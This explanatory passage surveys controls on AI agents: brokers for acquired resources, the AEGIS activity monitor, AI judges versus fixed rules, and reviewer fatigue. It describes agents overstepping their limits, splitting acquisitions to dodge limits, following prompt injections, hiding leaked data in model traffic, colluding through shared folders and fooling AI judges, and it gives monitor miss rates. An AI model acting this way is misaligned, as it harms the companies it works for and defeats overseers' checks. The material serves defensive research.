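A permitted action can also give an agent more authority than anyone intended. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The agent pays an allowed price to an approved provider and receives the computer, but it comes with an administrator's credential and a connection to the outside world. Every check on the purchase passes because none of them covers what the agent can do with the computer.

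Spending limits miss other cases too. An agent allowed to run only one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. An agent could also return a purchase for a refund and keep the credential that came with it.

In the September study, Zhu and Wang separate buying something from being allowed to use it. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, quarantines whatever the provider delivers. It gets authenticated information from the provider about what the item can actually do, and activates the item if its combination with everything the agent already holds stays within the task's limits. The agent never gets the credential, only a reference that it can use through the broker, which checks again at each use. Because the limits can apply to combinations, an agent may be allowed to read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both.

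The design has fixed rules, and Zhu and Wang could prove eight safety properties mathematically. One is that an agent can't get around a limit by splitting an acquisition into several smaller ones. In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected the system to real software for starting programs in containers. Both legitimate attempts to start a program worked, and none of the 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorized start.

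The proofs hold only under stated assumptions, including that every acquisition and use passes through the broker and that the provider's information is authentic. The broker refuses if information is missing. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of existing protocols and other sources and found that none supplied everything the broker needs, so at present it might have to refuse often. They also wrote the 60 sequences themselves. The results show that the program follows its rules, but those rules may not cover everything a resourceful agent might try.

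### Watching what an agent does

If a company can't judge every action in advance, it can watch the agent and stop it quickly. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this in November for supercomputers, where many researchers share the same storage and machines, in *Attestation is All You Need*. An agent on such a system can read a prompt injection in a shared data file and follow it. It can then leak data inside its encrypted messages to its language model, because the computing center has to allow those messages.

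The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile that lists the folders, servers and tools it may use and how much data it may move. Software in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report every second. A central program compares the reports with the profile and can slow the agent down, suspend it, or end its job and cancel its credentials. Unlike ordinary attestation, which gives evidence of which software is running, AEGIS gives evidence of what the software has done.

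AEGIS detected all four types of attack in each of three trials, after about half a second. On the same recorded attacks, the best conventional defense detected two of the four types. In one type, an agent leaves data in a shared folder and a second agent sends it out. Each agent looks harmless on its own, so AEGIS also compares their activity.

AEGIS detects an action about half a second after it has happened. The test attacks leaked at most about 520 bytes before detection, but an agent with a connection of one gigabit per second could send about 60 megabytes in half a second if nothing else limited it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest stronger checks in advance for selected resources.

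AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a system with a 7 percent false-alarm rate would still raise none in 42 actions about one time in 20 (0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05).

The system also depends on well-written profiles, because an attack breaks no rule if it stays within a profile that allows too much. AEGIS can use a language model to draft a profile from a description of the task, but Li and colleagues want a person to review the draft when security matters most.

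### Rules or judgment

The main objection to AI judges is that nobody can predict their decisions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ called non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". Suppose the invoice company forbids payments of more than $10,000 to any account less than 30 days old. An administrator can test the rule at $10,000 and at $10,001 and know how it will treat every other amount. With an AI judge, the wording of a supplier's email might change the verdict, and nobody can test every possible email.

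Making the judge consistent doesn't solve this. Roy and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in their model and still couldn't guarantee identical answers. Even if they had succeeded, an attacker who fooled the model once could fool it the same way every time.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) gives some evidence in favor of fixed checks. It describes a system that protects the cryptographic keys an agent uses to sign things. The fixed checks were the reason no attack succeeded against the protected version. The AI verifier only reduced the number of questions to the human operator. When the operator's instructions were specific, the verifier blocked all 60 attempts to substitute something else without asking the operator anything, but an attacker who chose the substitute's name carefully could bring all the questions back.

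One argument for using judgment is that rules don't cover every case. A rule about new accounts doesn't help against a forged $9,000 invoice, payable to an established supplier, for goods that never arrived. Rules also work less well on tools their authors have never seen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of working out what a tool does from its description. On 120 tools, a language model's answer about the main action matched that of human reviewers 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for keyword matching. Nobody had tried to disguise the tools, so the model's advantage might be smaller against an attacker.

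That experiment also suggests having the language model label the tool in advance, letting a person correct the label, and then using a fixed rule to decide what the agent may do with the tool. Beyond Zero uses AI to label documents in much the same way. A live judge can then handle the remaining cases, provided that it can block actions the rules allow but can't override the rules' refusals. With that limit, a fooled judge leaves the company no worse protected than the rules alone would, unless people have loosened the rules because they trust the judge.

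Auditors need a record of both what the judge decided and what happened, because an agent can carry on after a refusal or act on an approval that no longer applies. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) compared recorded decisions with the actual state of the systems. For three recent models, its detector correctly identified 418 authorized actions recorded as complete, with no false reports or omissions. Such an audit can show that an agent did what somebody approved, but not that the approval was wise.

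### A hundred interruptions a day

Even a fairly accurate check causes a lot of interruptions when agents are busy. Suppose that the invoice company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, nearly all of them legitimate, and that the check wrongly stops 1 percent:

*10,000 × 0.01 = 100 interruptions*

A hundred false alarms in an eight-hour day is about one every five minutes. If each takes three minutes to sort out, together they take five hours. If one of the 10,000 actions is harmful and the check catches it, the reviewer still has to recognize it among 101 alarms.

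Measured error rates vary widely, even for the same system. *Parallax* (2026) reports a check on agents' actions that stopped none of 50 legitimate actions in its normal setting and 18 of 50 in its strictest one. Most of the errors came from a classifier trained to spot prompt injection in text, which misclassified ordinary actions such as sending an email. The AI company Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an AI check called auto mode. The technology blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's results for the check's first stage and for the full version.

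| Check | Legitimate actions stopped | Interruptions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full check | 0.4% | 40 |
| Agentic-ZTA | 6.25% | 625 |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 8.5% | 850 |
| Parallax, strictest setting | 36% | 3,600 |

Anthropic's check has a low rate of false alarms, but it misses more as a result. On a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full check missed 17 percent. The rates also depend on the tasks. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a separate test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which the check missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. This is a secondhand account of a test on an older model, but the result is plausible because a judge can't compare an action with the user's intent when the intent is unclear.

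The employee who gave the agent its task is the obvious person to review its requests because she knows what she wanted, but she may still approve a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also slipped a dangerous command into a coding session in an experiment with 1,053 paid participants. People caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and auto mode caught it 89 percent of the time. After 50 or more earlier requests, people caught it only about 5 percent of the time. At one interruption every five minutes, the invoice company's reviewer would reach her fiftieth request in a little over four hours. Anthropic does have an interest in the experiment's result.

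A security team could answer instead, but its members don't know whether a supplier changed banks. In the SalesGenie example, the team that owns the document decides. Its members know the material, but answering takes up the time of employees who never used the agent. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to decide nearly all containments alone and pass only "a tiny percent" to people. If that means one in a thousand, a person would review only ten of every 10,000 wrongful containments before the people affected lost access.

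Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats the reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each question uses up. A company can save some of that attention by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, which cut permission requests by 84 percent according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which modeled reviewers who tire, concludes that asking fewer questions helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

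The invoice company could use a fixed rule to choose those questions. A person would review any payment to a new bank account, even if the AI judge approves it. If the judge flags a payment to a known account, the agent would save it as a draft and continue with other work. Someone would review the drafts at the end of the day, so some suppliers would get their money a day late.
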